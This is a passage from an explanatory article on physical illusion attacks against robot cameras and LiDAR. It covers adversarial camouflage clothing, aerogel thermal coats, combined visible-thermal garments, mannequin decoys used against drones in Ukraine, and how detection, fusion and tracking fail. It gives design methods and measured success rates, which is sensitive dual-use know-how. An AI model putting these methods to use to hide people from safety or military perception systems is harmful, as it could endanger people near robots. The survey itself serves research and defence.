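# Physical illusion attacks on robot perception: camouflage, mannequins and other deceptions of cameras and LiDAR

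## What is a physical illusion attack, and how do robots sense people?

A physical illusion attack is a deliberate change to a robot's surroundings that makes its working sensors and software report something false. The robot may be a drone, a driverless car or a warehouse cart. The attacker might use printed clothing, a dummy or an oddly shaped object, but does not break into the robot's computer or damage its hardware.

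A physical illusion attack can hide a person from a robot. For example, someone walks past a camera in a garment with a computed pattern, and the software that marks people in the image does not mark the wearer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes a recent garment with separate patterns for visible-light and thermal cameras. An attack can also make a robot detect a person who isn't there, as when a drone's software identifies a mannequin in uniform by a road as a soldier. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that Russian forces began to set up positions with mannequins along roads in occupied parts of Ukraine in November 2026. According to Geekweek Interia's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* (2026), the purpose is to confuse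 Ukrainian drones that use AI.

### Concealment, decoy and disguise

The patterned garment is a concealment, an illusion that makes the robot miss a real person or object. This error is called a missed detection. The mannequin is a decoy, an object that someone places to cause a false detection, in which the robot detects a person or thing that is not there. A disguise makes the robot assign the wrong class to something real that it has detected. For example, its software may label a military truck as a civilian one.

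The usual way to tell a decoy from a disguise is by what the attacker wants the robot to report. A decoy, such as a mannequin, adds a person to the scene, while a disguise changes the identity of something that matters in its own right. The two overlap because a mannequin is also a real object, and one could say that the software has given it the wrong class. The category can also depend on the software. If a person hides under a cardboard box, a detector that recognizes only people misses them, but one that also recognizes boxes reports a box, which makes the same trick a disguise.

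Robots can recover from some of these errors more easily than others. A false detection adds an entry to the robot's records, which the robot can correct by looking more closely. A missed detection leaves no entry, so nothing prompts the robot to take a closer look. If the robot misidentifies a disguised object, the object is still on its map and the robot can steer around it, but it applies the wrong rules to it.

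Researchers who study road vehicles use a similar division under other names. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of computer security survey), distinguish hiding attacks from appearing or creating attacks. They divide wrong-class attacks into targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, and non-targeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. They also list attacks that shift an object's reported position, which fit none of the three types above because the object is real and its class is correct.

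### What the definition leaves out

An attacker can also send energy straight into a sensor. A common target is LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. In *SoK*, another survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how an external laser emits pulses timed to imitate real reflections, creating points where nothing stands. Other attackers transmit radio waves at a radar or use sound to shake a camera's stabiliser. These attacks need active equipment, usually close to the robot and aimed at it, whereas a patterned coat or a mannequin needs no power or aiming and acts on every robot that passes.

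Projected images are near the border between physical illusions and attacks on the sensor itself. A projector that casts an image of a pedestrian onto a road changes the scene, and the camera correctly records the light the road reflects. An infrared laser pointed into the lens changes only what happens inside the camera.

Digital attacks are also distinct from physical illusions. In a digital attack, the attacker alters pixel values or distance readings after the sensor has produced them, or corrupts the examples from which the software learns. The attacker has already compromised the software in some systems that react to a physical trigger, such as a traffic cone, even though the reaction looks like the result of an illusion.

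The same errors can happen by accident, as when a robot mistakes a shop-window dummy or a poster of someone for a real person. An event is an attack only if someone intended it, and sensor data do not record intent. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From bits to atoms* for treating safety (random faults) and security (deliberate attacks) together, because a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same failure.

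### An unsettled vocabulary

The literature has no agreed name for this class of attack, and almost every recent survey classifies the same printed shirt differently. Li and colleagues class it as a physical adversarial attack and treat sensor spoofing and jamming separately. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial attacks as digital and sensor spoofing as physical, and lists stickers and patches under spoofing. It uses "physical attack" to mean tampering with hardware. Feng and colleagues also put printed patches under visual sensor spoofing and treat them as a hardware security problem, although the camera works as designed when it sees one.

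The category closest to the idea of a changed scene is "physical and environmental threats" in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It covers deformed objects and misleading text in a robot's surroundings. The paper's overview also classifies adversarial patches as changes to the environment, but its detailed discussion puts most of them with attacks on the way a model combines vision and language. Zhang and colleagues sort attacks mainly by sensor. They put printed patches with lasers and infrared lamps under camera attacks, and cardboard, reflective surfaces and 3D-printed shapes in a group called "physical objects or agent behavior". Khan and colleagues' distinction between physical-world attacks and sensor attacks is the closest to the definition used here, but their survey covers only road vehicles, not drones or other robots.

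Naming matters when comparing defences. Some newer LiDAR units vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature, so that they can reject light from someone else's laser. These techniques do nothing against a strange object on the road, because the object reflects the sensor's own pulses, but a survey may still list them as defences against "LiDAR attacks".

### What each sensor measures about a body

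A visible-light camera records how much red, green and blue light arrives from each direction. Its image of a person shows the outline, the skin and especially the clothing, which covers most of the body. The camera does not measure distance directly, but software can estimate it from apparent size or from two cameras side by side. Images get worse at dusk because the camera needs light. Colour and texture make up much of the information the software receives, so a person can change a good part of it by choosing the print on a coat.

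A thermal camera records long-wave infrared radiation (roughly 8 to 14 micrometres), which all objects at everyday temperatures give off, warmer surfaces more than cooler ones. Bare skin at about 33 °C stands out brightly against a cool background and clothing less so, but on a hot day a person may hardly stand out at all. The camera works in complete darkness. Ordinary dye has little effect on the image, so a pattern visible to a thermal camera has to consist of differences in surface temperature, or in how well the surface emits or reflects infrared. An unheated mannequin drifts towards air temperature, though sunlight can make it warmer.

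LiDAR sends out short pulses of near-infrared laser light and times their echoes. If an echo returns after time *t*, the distance is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light; for a person 20 m away, *t* is about 133 billionths of a second. Pulses sent in many directions produce a point cloud, the set of 3D points from one scan. A person appears in it as a shape with a position and a size. Most units also record the strength of each echo, but the colour of a shirt has little effect on the scan. To change the point cloud, an attacker has to change the shape or the way its surfaces return the laser light.

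Radar works similarly, using radio waves. It measures distance, direction and, through the Doppler shift (the change in frequency that motion causes), the speed at which something approaches or recedes. It keeps working in fog and rain, and radio waves pass through most fabric. Its angular resolution is much lower than that of a camera or LiDAR, so it gives a poor outline of a body. A person also returns a weaker echo than a car. Radar can detect a walking person by the movement of the trunk and limbs, but a mannequin or a person standing still is harder to separate from the background.

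A deception designed for a sensor that measures one of these quantities may not work on a sensor that measures another. This is the main reason for putting several sensors on one robot.

### From sensor to action

Suppose a person is standing 20 m ahead of a ground robot that has a camera and a LiDAR. The camera produces an image and the LiDAR produces a point cloud several times a second.

The detector is the software that marks objects in the sensor data. For images, it is usually a neural network such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN, which returns a list of rectangles, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The person in our example might be listed as "person, 0.83". The list also contains many weak candidates, so the software discards every detection below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a concealment only has to lower the person's score from 0.83 to 0.49,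 and a decoy only has to score 0.51. The operator can lower the threshold to catch more concealed people, but will then get more false detections from bushes and signposts.

Sensor fusion then combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene. In early fusion, the software merges the raw or lightly processed data before it detects objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares the results. It projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the image and measures the overlap with the camera's rectangle, usually as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If this ratio exceeds a set value, the software treats the two detections as one object.

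A system that reports a person only when both sensors agree resists decoys, but an attacker can hide a person from it by defeating either sensor. If one detection is enough, the attacker must defeat both sensors to hide someone, but can cause a false alarm by deceiving just one. Real systems weigh the evidence in more elaborate ways, but they cannot avoid this trade-off entirely. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers had evaluated only 4 against a system with sensor fusion.

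Tracking software then links detections over time. It predicts where the person should be in the next frame, looks for a detection near that place, and keeps the track through a few misses. Suppose the robot drops a track after five misses in a row. If a garment hides its wearer in half of all frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of missing the person in all of the next five frames is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. The chance rises to 33 per cent if the garment works in 80 per cent of frames, and to 77 per cent if it works in 95 per cent. Real frames are not independent, because pose and viewing angle change slowly, so misses tend to come in longer runs than this calculation suggests. Still, a garment that works in most frames may leave the person on the robot's map. Zhang and colleagues give an attack their top grade for continuity only if it succeeds in at least 90 per cent of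 frames.

The robot adds each tracked person to its map with a position and often a predicted path. Many ground robots also keep a plain obstacle map, which marks occupied space without identifying what occupies it. A robot that fails to recognise a person can therefore still avoid them as an obstacle. But it would treat them like a post and leave no extra room in case they suddenly stepped sideways.

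Finally, the motion planner uses the map to choose a path and a speed. The robot may slow down, stop, go around an obstacle, or continue if the map shows a clear path. A robot that reports to people also sends the map, or a summary of it, to its human teammates, who then act on any errors in it.

This chain can weaken a deception or strengthen it. Zhang and colleagues stress how many errors are lost on the way. To change the robot's movement, an error has to survive fusion, last long enough for the tracker, and lie close enough to the robot's path, so fooling a detector does not guarantee harm. Ma and colleagues emphasise that small errors can grow as they pass from perception to decision to action, and that the modules rarely pass on their uncertainty explicitly. In the example above, the planner may receive only the word "person", with no sign of whether the score was 0.51 or 0.98. The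 two accounts fit together if one separates brief errors from lasting ones. Tracking filters out a single bad frame, but once an error has lasted long enough to become a track, later stages tend to use it as if it were correct. The prediction stage may even give a false object at medium distance a path that crosses the robot's own.

### Why distance helps the deceiver

The number of measurements that fall on a person drops quickly with distance, and a simple calculation shows how quickly. Assume a LiDAR whose beams lie 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. Treat the person as a flat upright rectangle, 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall, that faces the sensor, and assume that every pulse that hits it returns one point. At distance *r*, neighbouring beams are *r* times the angle apart, with the angle in radians (0.2 degrees is 0.0035 and 0.4 degrees is 0.0070). The number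 of points in one scan is then roughly

*N* ≈ (0.5 × 1.7) / (*r*² × 0.0035 × 0.0070).

| Distance | Gap between beams (across × up) | Columns × rows on the person | Points per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 7 cm × 14 cm | 7.2 × 12.2 | about 87 |
| 40 m | 14 cm × 28 cm | 3.6 × 6.1 | about 22 |

Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the points, because the gaps between beams double both horizontally and vertically. A scan contains only whole rows and columns, so the count at 40 m would be around 18 to 28, depending on where the beams fall. At 80 m, about five points remain. The true figures would usually be lower, because a body does not fill the rectangle and dark or slanted surfaces return fewer echoes.

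Cameras also lose detail with distance. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the same person is about 140 pixels tall at 20 m and 70 at 40 m. In a thermal image with the same field of view and a common width of 640 pixels, the person is about 47 pixels tall at 20 m and 24 at 40 m.

With only 22 points, the scan doesn't show a face or hands, and the arms may merge with the trunk. Most of the features that distinguish a person from a mannequin are missing, so a crude dummy of the right height and width may be enough to fool the detector. Hiding a person also gets easier, because there are fewer points to suppress and the detector's score probably starts closer to the threshold.

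Fine printed patterns are an exception. The camera has to resolve their detail for them to work, and at long range the print blurs into a flat colour. Zhang and colleagues note that camera patches are harder to keep effective when the target is far away or moving, because the view changes while the pattern stays the same. A patterned garment may therefore work best at middle range, where the camera can still resolve the pattern.

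A robot can also change its distance from the target. At 2 m/s, it moves from 40 m away to 20 m away in ten seconds, where its LiDAR gets four times as many points on the target.

### How researchers test and score the attacks

Adversarial patterns are patterns or shapes computed to make a particular kind of detector fail. Most come from an optimisation in which a computer repeatedly changes a pattern to lower the detector's score. How well this works depends on what the attacker knows about the detector. In a white-box test, the attacker has the full detector, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which change lowers the score fastest. In a black-box test, the attacker sees only the detector's inputs and outputs, or prepares the pattern on a different detector and hopes it also works on the target. In a grey-box test, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the detector's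 design but not its trained values.

White-box results show what is possible against a known system, but black-box results, though usually weaker, are a better guide to what would work on an unfamiliar robot. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while studies of LiDAR and radar mostly assume white-box access. A mannequin copies what a person looks like, so whoever places it does not have to know which detector the robot runs.

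Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of test cases in which the deception worked. Studies can count cases differently and so report very different rates for the same attack. Suppose a person walks past a robot for 200 frames, and the detector marks them in 160 frames when they wear ordinary clothes but only 40 when they wear a patterned garment. One study may report 80 per cent, because the detector missed the garment wearer in 160 of 200 frames. Another may count only the 160 frames in which the detector would normally have succeeded. If all 40 remaining detections fall among these, the garment hid the wearer in 120 of them, or 75 per cent. A study that counts whole encounters would report zero if the 40 detections were enough to keep the person on the robot's map throughout the walk.

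The success rate also depends on the confidence threshold, since a stricter threshold discards more detections and makes any concealment look more effective. For a disguise, the rate depends on whether the study counts any wrong class as a success or only the one the attacker wanted. Two success rates are comparable only if both studies counted the same thing at the same threshold and included a comparison with ordinary clothes or objects.

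The test setting matters at least as much. An attack may succeed on stored images but fail outdoors, where light, wrinkles and viewing angle vary. Only 15 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues examined included real-world tests, and even fewer tested in different weather.

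## How can clothing hide a person from visible-light and thermal cameras?

Clothing can hide its wearer from a camera in two ways. Ordinary camouflage makes a person look like the background. An adversarial pattern lowers the score that a detector gives the wearer, though people nearby may still see them easily.

Military camouflage uses blocks of colour to break up the body's outline so that it blends into trees, grass or sand. Each pattern usually suits only one setting. 焦 (Jiao, 2026) points out in *“迷彩变色龙”的隐身密码* that a green woodland uniform is conspicuous in a stony desert, and that body heat can give away a soldier whose colours match perfectly. Software also finds objects that resemble their surroundings in colour, texture and shape harder to detect than ordinary ones, according to *Camouflaged object detection via context and texture-aware hierarchical interaction*.

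A detector learns from labelled photographs which combinations of edges, colours and textures go with the class "person", and these may differ from the features people rely on. Adversarial patterns on clothing disrupt the features the detector has learned. Even a garish pattern can hide the wearer, because the detector does not assess how unusual clothing looks.

In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) compared background-matching colours with an adversarial pattern called FCA on simulated cars in city streets. They used average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that drops when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The detector Faster R-CNN scored 0.479 on plain cars, 0.247 on background-matching cars and 0.151 on FCA cars. A newer detector, Co-DETR, scored 0.596, 0.540 and 0.278, so matching the background made little difference to it. Twenty volunteers rated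 the background-matching cars as more natural than the FCA cars, with average scores of 6.3 and 3.1.

### How a computer designs the pattern

The first adversarial patterns for hiding people were small. In 2019, Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé printed one on a sheet of paper, and a detector failed to detect the person holding it. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes how researchers repeated a pattern across whole garments in 2022 so that it worked from several sides, and how several of them designed clothing on a 3D model of a person in 2023.

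*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent version of this method. It starts with a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers. The computer can change only the print, which consists of small square tiles in camouflage colours. It can move and resize the areas of colour within each tile, make their edges smoother or more jagged, and choose which tile goes where.

The computer then renders the dressed figure, calculating the image a camera would take from many angles and distances. It adjusts the light on the figure and pastes the result into street photographs. Wang and colleagues made sunny, rainy, dusk and night versions of each of 912 photographs, for a total of 3,648 images, and kept a third of these for testing.

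Next, the detector processes the images. The quantity to reduce, known as the loss, is the "person" score of the rectangle that best matches the figure's true position. In simplified form, the computer looks for the print *T* that minimises

*L*(*T*) = average of *s*(*T*, *v*, *l*, *b*) over all *v*, *l* and *b*,

where *s* is the score that the detector gives the wearer from view *v*, in light *l* and against background *b*. Wang and colleagues add terms that make neighbouring tiles join neatly. Every step from print to score is a smooth calculation, so the computer can work out how a small change in any part of the print would affect the score. It makes the changes that lower the score, then repeats the whole process many times.

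Researchers call this averaging over conditions "expectation over transformation", and it favours prints that work from all sides. Suppose one print gives the wearer a confidence score of 0.1 from the front but 0.8 from the side, and another gives 0.4 from both. The averages are 0.45 and 0.40, so the computer selects the second print. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the second print hides the wearer from both directions, while the first works only from the front.

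Finally, someone has to print and sew the garment. To prepare for this, designers can restrict the computer to printable colours and randomly bend the simulated cloth to imitate folds.

In simulation, the AdvTiles clothing had an average attack success rate of 86.2 per cent across several detectors, compared with 12.6 per cent for the 2019 patch. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested clothing on simulated people in many postures and found that older designs did especially badly when the figure changed posture. An older patch called AdvYOLO, repeated over the whole garment, hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in 2.7 per cent of cases. Their own pattern did so in 93 per cent, but in only 59 per cent when they optimised it without varying the figure's size.

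These rates depend on how closely the detector's rectangle must fit the person to count as a detection. Researchers measure the fit with the overlap ratio from the previous section, calculated here between the detector's rectangle and the person's true position. For an older garment called AdvTexture, Yan and colleagues measured a success rate of 8 per cent against Faster R-CNN when a ratio of 0.01 was enough for a detection, and 62 per cent when the ratio had to reach 0.5. So in about 54 per cent of cases, the detector reported a person in roughly the right place but with a badly fitting rectangle. A robot might well stop for such a detection, although the stricter rule counts it as a successful concealment. Both studies of thermal clothing below use the 0.5 rule.

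### Changing a person's thermal image

The infrared radiation that leaves a surface depends on its temperature and its emissivity. Emissivity is the radiation that a surface gives off as a share of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. It is above 0.9 for skin and most fabrics and below 0.1 for shiny aluminium. An opaque surface with low emissivity reflects most of the infrared that reaches it, so the radiation that arrives at the camera is roughly proportional to

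*ε* *T*⁴ + (1 − *ε*) *T*₀⁴,

where *ε* is the emissivity, *T* the temperature of the surface and *T*₀ the temperature of the surroundings it reflects, both in kelvin.

Aluminium film on a coat can look cooler to a thermal camera than the cloth around it, even when both are at the same temperature. If both are at 28 °C in surroundings at 15 °C, film with an emissivity of 0.1 sends out about as much radiation as a perfect emitter at 16 °C. Outdoors the film may look colder still, because it can reflect a clear sky.

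Insulation lowers the temperature of the surface itself. It slows the flow of heat from the body, so the cloth outside it stays closer to air temperature. Once the temperatures have settled, the outside of a coat is at

*T*(surface) = *T*(air) + (*T*(skin) − *T*(air)) × *R*ₐ / (*R*ₐ + *R*),

where *R* is the thermal resistance of the clothing and *R*ₐ that of the thin layer of air around it. As round figures, let *R*ₐ be 0.1 and *R* be 0.05 m²K/W for a light coat. With skin at 33 °C and air at 20 °C, the outside of the coat is at 28.7 °C. Aerogel is a very light solid full of tiny pores, and 6 mm of it adds a resistance of about 0.3. The cloth over it then drops to 22.9 °C, so a piece of aerogel inside the coat shows up in a thermal image as a dark area nearly 6 °C cooler than the cloth around it.

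Some designs use both methods. For example, the device in *Ultra-Broadband Microwave Absorption and Programmable Multispectral Camouflage Enabled by Neural-Network-Driven Impedance-Gradient Metadevices* uses insulating foam and has an emissivity of 0.38.

### The aerogel coat

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, made a coat that looks ordinary to the eye but shows an adversarial pattern in a thermal image. The coat is lined with 36 squares of aerogel, each 6 cm across. Together they cover only about 0.13 m², so much of the wearer still looks warm. The researchers optimised the squares' positions and angles to lower the detector's score, with a second term in the loss to keep the squares apart.

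In simulation, the coat's success rate rose from 22 per cent with 6 insulating squares to 86 per cent with 36, then slipped to 84 per cent with 60. An earlier study by the same group found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect, probably because a uniformly dark figure still has a recognisable human outline, whereas scattered squares disrupt the features inside it.

The researchers built the simulation from real thermal photographs, which they wrapped around 3D models of a person and a coat. They photographed the clothing by day and by night, indoors and outdoors, because its thermal appearance changes with the conditions. During the optimisation, the computer switched between these photographs at random and slightly varied the position and brightness of the squares.

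In the main physical test, volunteers stood 3, 5 or 7 m from a thermal camera and turned on the spot. The same people wore the optimised coat, an ordinary coat and a coat with 36 aerogel squares in random positions. The researchers took 6,000 images from 100 videos, with 2,000 images for each coat. They then ran the detector YOLOv9 on the images with a confidence threshold of 0.7. It missed the wearer in the following shares of images.

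| Coat | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Aerogel squares in random positions | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Aerogel squares in optimised positions | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The random coat separates the effect of the material from the effect of the arrangement. Placing aerogel squares at random raised the share of misses by 15 to 19 percentage points. Putting them in the right places added another 54 points in both settings.

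This was a white-box test, because the researchers had designed the pattern against the same YOLOv9 detector. The threshold of 0.7 also made the coat more effective. In simulation, lowering the threshold reduced the success rate, though the optimised coat still did much better than the other two.

### One garment for two cameras

A robot that also has a visible-light camera can still detect someone wearing the aerogel coat, because the coat looks ordinary in daylight. Hiding from both cameras is harder because the same cloth must carry both the visible and thermal patterns. One earlier design put transparent low-emissivity film over a printed fabric, but the film blocked 30 per cent of the light and dimmed the print. Putting the print on top would not help, because ordinary ink and fabric emit infrared well and would mask the film.

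Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, avoid this conflict by dividing a shirt and trousers into cells 2.5 cm across, each with only one material on its surface. A cell is either printed fabric, which can have any colour and shows the warmth of the body, or aluminium film, which has a fixed colour and looks cool. They write the appearance of cell *i* as

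*X*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ [*r*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ(body)] + (1 − *p*ᵢ) [*r*(film), *g*(film), *b*(film), *t*(film)].

In this formula, *r*, *g* and *b* are the amounts of red, green and blue in the visible image, and *t* is the brightness in the thermal image. The cell is fabric if *p*ᵢ is 1, which removes the second half of the formula, and film if *p*ᵢ is 0, which removes the first. The computer chooses *p*ᵢ for every cell and the colours of the fabric cells. The other values are constants that the researchers measured.

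The optimisation works by small changes, but each cell must be either all fabric or all film. If *p*ᵢ could take any value between 0 and 1 until the end, rounding it would change the pattern after the computer had fitted the colours to it. In each round, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues therefore fix a random 70 per cent of the cells as fabric or film and adjust the colours there, while adjusting *p*ᵢ in the other cells. In simulation, this raised the success rate against a visible-light YOLOv11 detector from 48 to 99 per cent.

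They tested the clothing on four ways of combining the cameras. Besides early and late fusion, they used mid-fusion, in which the detector partly processes each image and then merges the intermediate results. The fourth system used two independent YOLOv11 detectors, one for each camera. They optimised a pattern against each design, and in simulation these patterns hid the wearer in 99.6 per cent of cases on average.

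In the physical test, the researchers filmed five volunteers, in groups of two to four, with a phone and a thermal camera. They filmed indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at distances of 2 to 15 m and from all angles around the volunteers. They took one pair of images per second from the 116 videos, for a total of 5,220 pairs. The table gives the percentage of people that each detector missed at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

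| Clothing | Early fusion | Mid-fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11, visible | YOLOv11, thermal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| Random pattern of print and film | 15.6 | 21.5 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 14.2 |
| Earlier patch, held in the hand | 33.4 | 33.3 | 27.6 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 27.5 |
| Optimised pattern | 73.5 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 71.0 |

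The random pattern hid people no better than ordinary clothes, so the film had no measurable effect without the right arrangement. The optimised pattern raised the average share of people the detectors missed by about 57 percentage points, from a baseline of 14 per cent.

All three fusion detectors, which merge the visible and thermal images, missed more people than either independent detector. A robot that ran both independent detectors and accepted a report from either would miss fewer still. It would miss a person only when both failed, which the figures in the table imply happened in somewhere between 26 and 61 per cent of image pairs.

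A success rate of 71 per cent also does not keep a person off a robot's map for long. Under the rule from the previous section, a robot drops a track after five misses in a row. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the wearer in all of any five consecutive frames would be 18 per cent.

### Why clothing works less well in reality

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhyCamo*, attribute the gap between simulation and reality to printing a pattern and then photographing it. The printer distorts the colours and shapes, and the light and the camera's viewpoint change them further. Real clothes also crease, arms cover parts of the pattern, and people in a group block one another. A simulation omits these effects unless its designers add them.

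The detectors also do worse on real images. In the visible-thermal study, they missed people in ordinary clothes in about 0.3 per cent of simulated cases and 14 per cent of real ones. A simulation can therefore exaggerate both how well a garment hides its wearer and how reliably a detector finds people in ordinary clothes.

The aerogel coat's performance dropped less, from 86 per cent in simulation to between 77 and 80 per cent in the main test. Its pattern is coarse and uses no printed colours, and its 3D model came from real thermal photographs. The volunteers also stood no more than 7 m away, while the visible-thermal test covered distances up to 15 m.

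Zhu, Huang and colleagues measured how the aerogel coat performed under different conditions:

- **Angle.** At 5 m, the success rate stayed above 77 per cent all the way round. It was higher at the front and back than at the sides, where the coat has fewer squares.
- **Distance.** The rate was above 78 per cent between 3 and 8 m, then dropped quickly.
- **Posture.** Standing with arms at the sides gave 81 per cent. Lifting or spreading the arms cost 4 to 8 points, and crossing them over the chest cost 20. Sitting with crossed arms gave 56 per cent.
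- **Weather.** The rate was 78 per cent in sunshine, 76 per cent under cloud and 75 per cent in fog.
- **Time.** It fell from 83 to 78 per cent over five hours of wear.

The size of the squares could explain the limit on distance. With the thermal camera from the previous section's example, a 6 cm square is about four pixels wide at 8 m and less than two at 20 m, so the pattern blurs. A lens with a narrower field of view would keep the pattern sharp and effective at longer range. With a wide lens, a robot approaching from far away might detect the wearer at first, then lose them as it gets closer.

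Hot weather probably matters more than fog or cloud. Zhu, Huang and colleagues note that above about 30 °C the aerogel gets close to body temperature and the pattern fades. The formula for insulation also shows that the temperature difference between the aerogel squares and the rest of the coat shrinks from nearly 6 °C to 1.3 °C when the air warms from 20 to 30 °C.

### An unfamiliar detector

Changing the detector reduced the success rate more than most changes in the weather or the wearer's posture. In physical tests, the coat designed against YOLOv9 hid its wearer from the related detector YOLOv8 in 50 per cent of images. The rate was 31 per cent against Cascade R-CNN and 19 per cent against DINO, which has a very different internal design. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, in which the pattern picks up features that matter only to one detector while the computer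 is lowering that detector's score.

Yan and colleagues' results also suggest that patterns transfer best between similar detectors. In simulation, a pattern optimised against Faster R-CNN hid people from its close relative Mask R-CNN in 96 per cent of cases, but from YOLOv9 in 56 per cent and YOLOv3 in 40 per cent. However, a pattern for YOLOv8 worked against YOLOv9 in only 14 per cent of cases, despite the detectors' similar names.

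An attacker who does not know which detector a robot uses can optimise clothing against several at once. Zhu, Huang and colleagues optimised a second coat against YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR. This raised the success rate in physical tests to 68 per cent against YOLOv8, 60 per cent against Cascade R-CNN and 57 per cent against DINO, none of which had been used in the optimisation.

The effect was larger for the visible-thermal clothing, at least in simulation. Patterns for the three fusion designs hid the wearer from the independent YOLOv11 detectors in 1 per cent of cases or fewer. A pattern for all four designs together succeeded in 96 per cent of cases against those detectors, and in 76 to 99 per cent against four systems that Zhu, Zeng and colleagues had kept out of the optimisation. Those four are all published research models, so a company's own detector, trained on different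 images, could give a different result.

### Hiding from people as well as machines

In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reports watching Simon Weckert's shirt, an art project, in action. Attention may be welcome for an art project, but it is a drawback for anyone who also wants to avoid human observers.

The simplest solution is to restrict the colours, as Wang and colleagues do with their camouflage tiles. Yan and colleagues choose theirs from military colour schemes such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey, and penalise colours that stray from them. They also steer the print towards the moderate, irregular contrast of real camouflage. These penalties raised their measure of colour similarity from 64 to 75 per cent. They designed the clothing to hide soldiers from drones, but the optimisation included no views from directly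 overhead. The simulated camera was never more than 18 degrees above the horizontal, an angle at which a drone 50 m away is only about 16 m higher than the person.

Restricting the pattern makes it less effective against detectors, as Xie and colleagues found with their simulated cars. They scored naturalness with GPT-4o, an AI model that can process images. When it had detailed instructions, its average scores for seven kinds of camouflage had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the human volunteers. A pattern optimised only against detectors reduced the average precision of the YOLOv8 detector to 0.124 and scored 3.8 for naturalness. The version the researchers chose scored 5.9 for naturalness, but YOLOv8's average precision was higher, at 0.218.

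The pattern's advantage over detectors was much less clear on a real object. Xie and colleagues printed the pattern on paper, stuck it to a toy truck and photographed the truck on asphalt. The pattern made the truck easier for YOLOv8 to detect, raising its score from 0.739 to 0.838, but it lowered the score of another detector, GroundingDINO, from 0.922 to 0.802.

Clothing can also show its pattern only when the wearer needs it. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a garment that combines heating units with dyes that change colour when warm. It looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer switches on the heat, and a pattern appears within 50 seconds. The heated garment affects both visible and infrared images, with a success rate above 80 per cent in physical tests.

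In October 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and Peking University published a paper in *Nature Communications* on CephCam, a camouflage system inspired by octopuses and cuttlefish. *Невидим для человека и для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) describes it as a set of cameras and screens rather than a fabric. The cameras record the surroundings, and a computer calculates a pattern that matches their main colours and lowers detectors' scores. OLED screens on the object display the pattern, and the system can update it when the surroundings change.

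The researchers first tested CephCam on images of cars in six settings, including a city, a forest, a desert and snow. In one experiment, 107 volunteers rated how well the cars blended in. In another, 112 people searched for the cars. They found fewer cars with CephCam than with the best competing patterns, and took longer to find them. Patterns optimised against a single detector again worked less well on other detectors, and optimising against several together improved the results.

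The physical prototype is a one-twelfth-scale model Land Rover with three screens on its bonnet, doors and roof. An external server with ten graphics cards does the heavier calculations. A wearable version would need to replace the rigid screens with a colour-changing surface that bends with the body. Jiao reports that some laboratory films can change colour in less than a second when a small voltage is applied, but most adaptive camouflage for soldiers is still being tested and engineered.

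## Can a person be hidden from LiDAR, or from a camera and LiDAR together?

People carrying everyday objects have gone undetected in LiDAR scans, both in simulation and on a test field. Laser pulses still hit them and their points still appeared in the scan, but the detectors did not mark a person there. Researchers have also printed traffic cones and generated digital pedestrians that camera and LiDAR detectors both miss, but none of the tests below hid a real person from both.

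### What changes a point cloud

Colour does not affect the distances that LiDAR measures, so the adversarial prints from the previous section do not move the points it records. Cao, Xiao and colleagues therefore relied on shape alone in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

Dyes can affect the strength of an echo, though less than their visible colour suggests. LiDAR uses near-infrared light, which many dyes barely absorb, so a black shirt and a white one may return similar echoes. For a surface wide enough to fill the beam, the strength of the echo is proportional to *ρ*/*r*², where *ρ* is the share of the laser light that the surface reflects and *r* is its distance. The sensor's maximum range for that surface is therefore proportional to √*ρ*. A sensor that registers a surface with 80 per cent reflectance at 200 m would register one with 10 per cent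 at up to about 71 m, so a robot 20 m away would still detect the darker surface.

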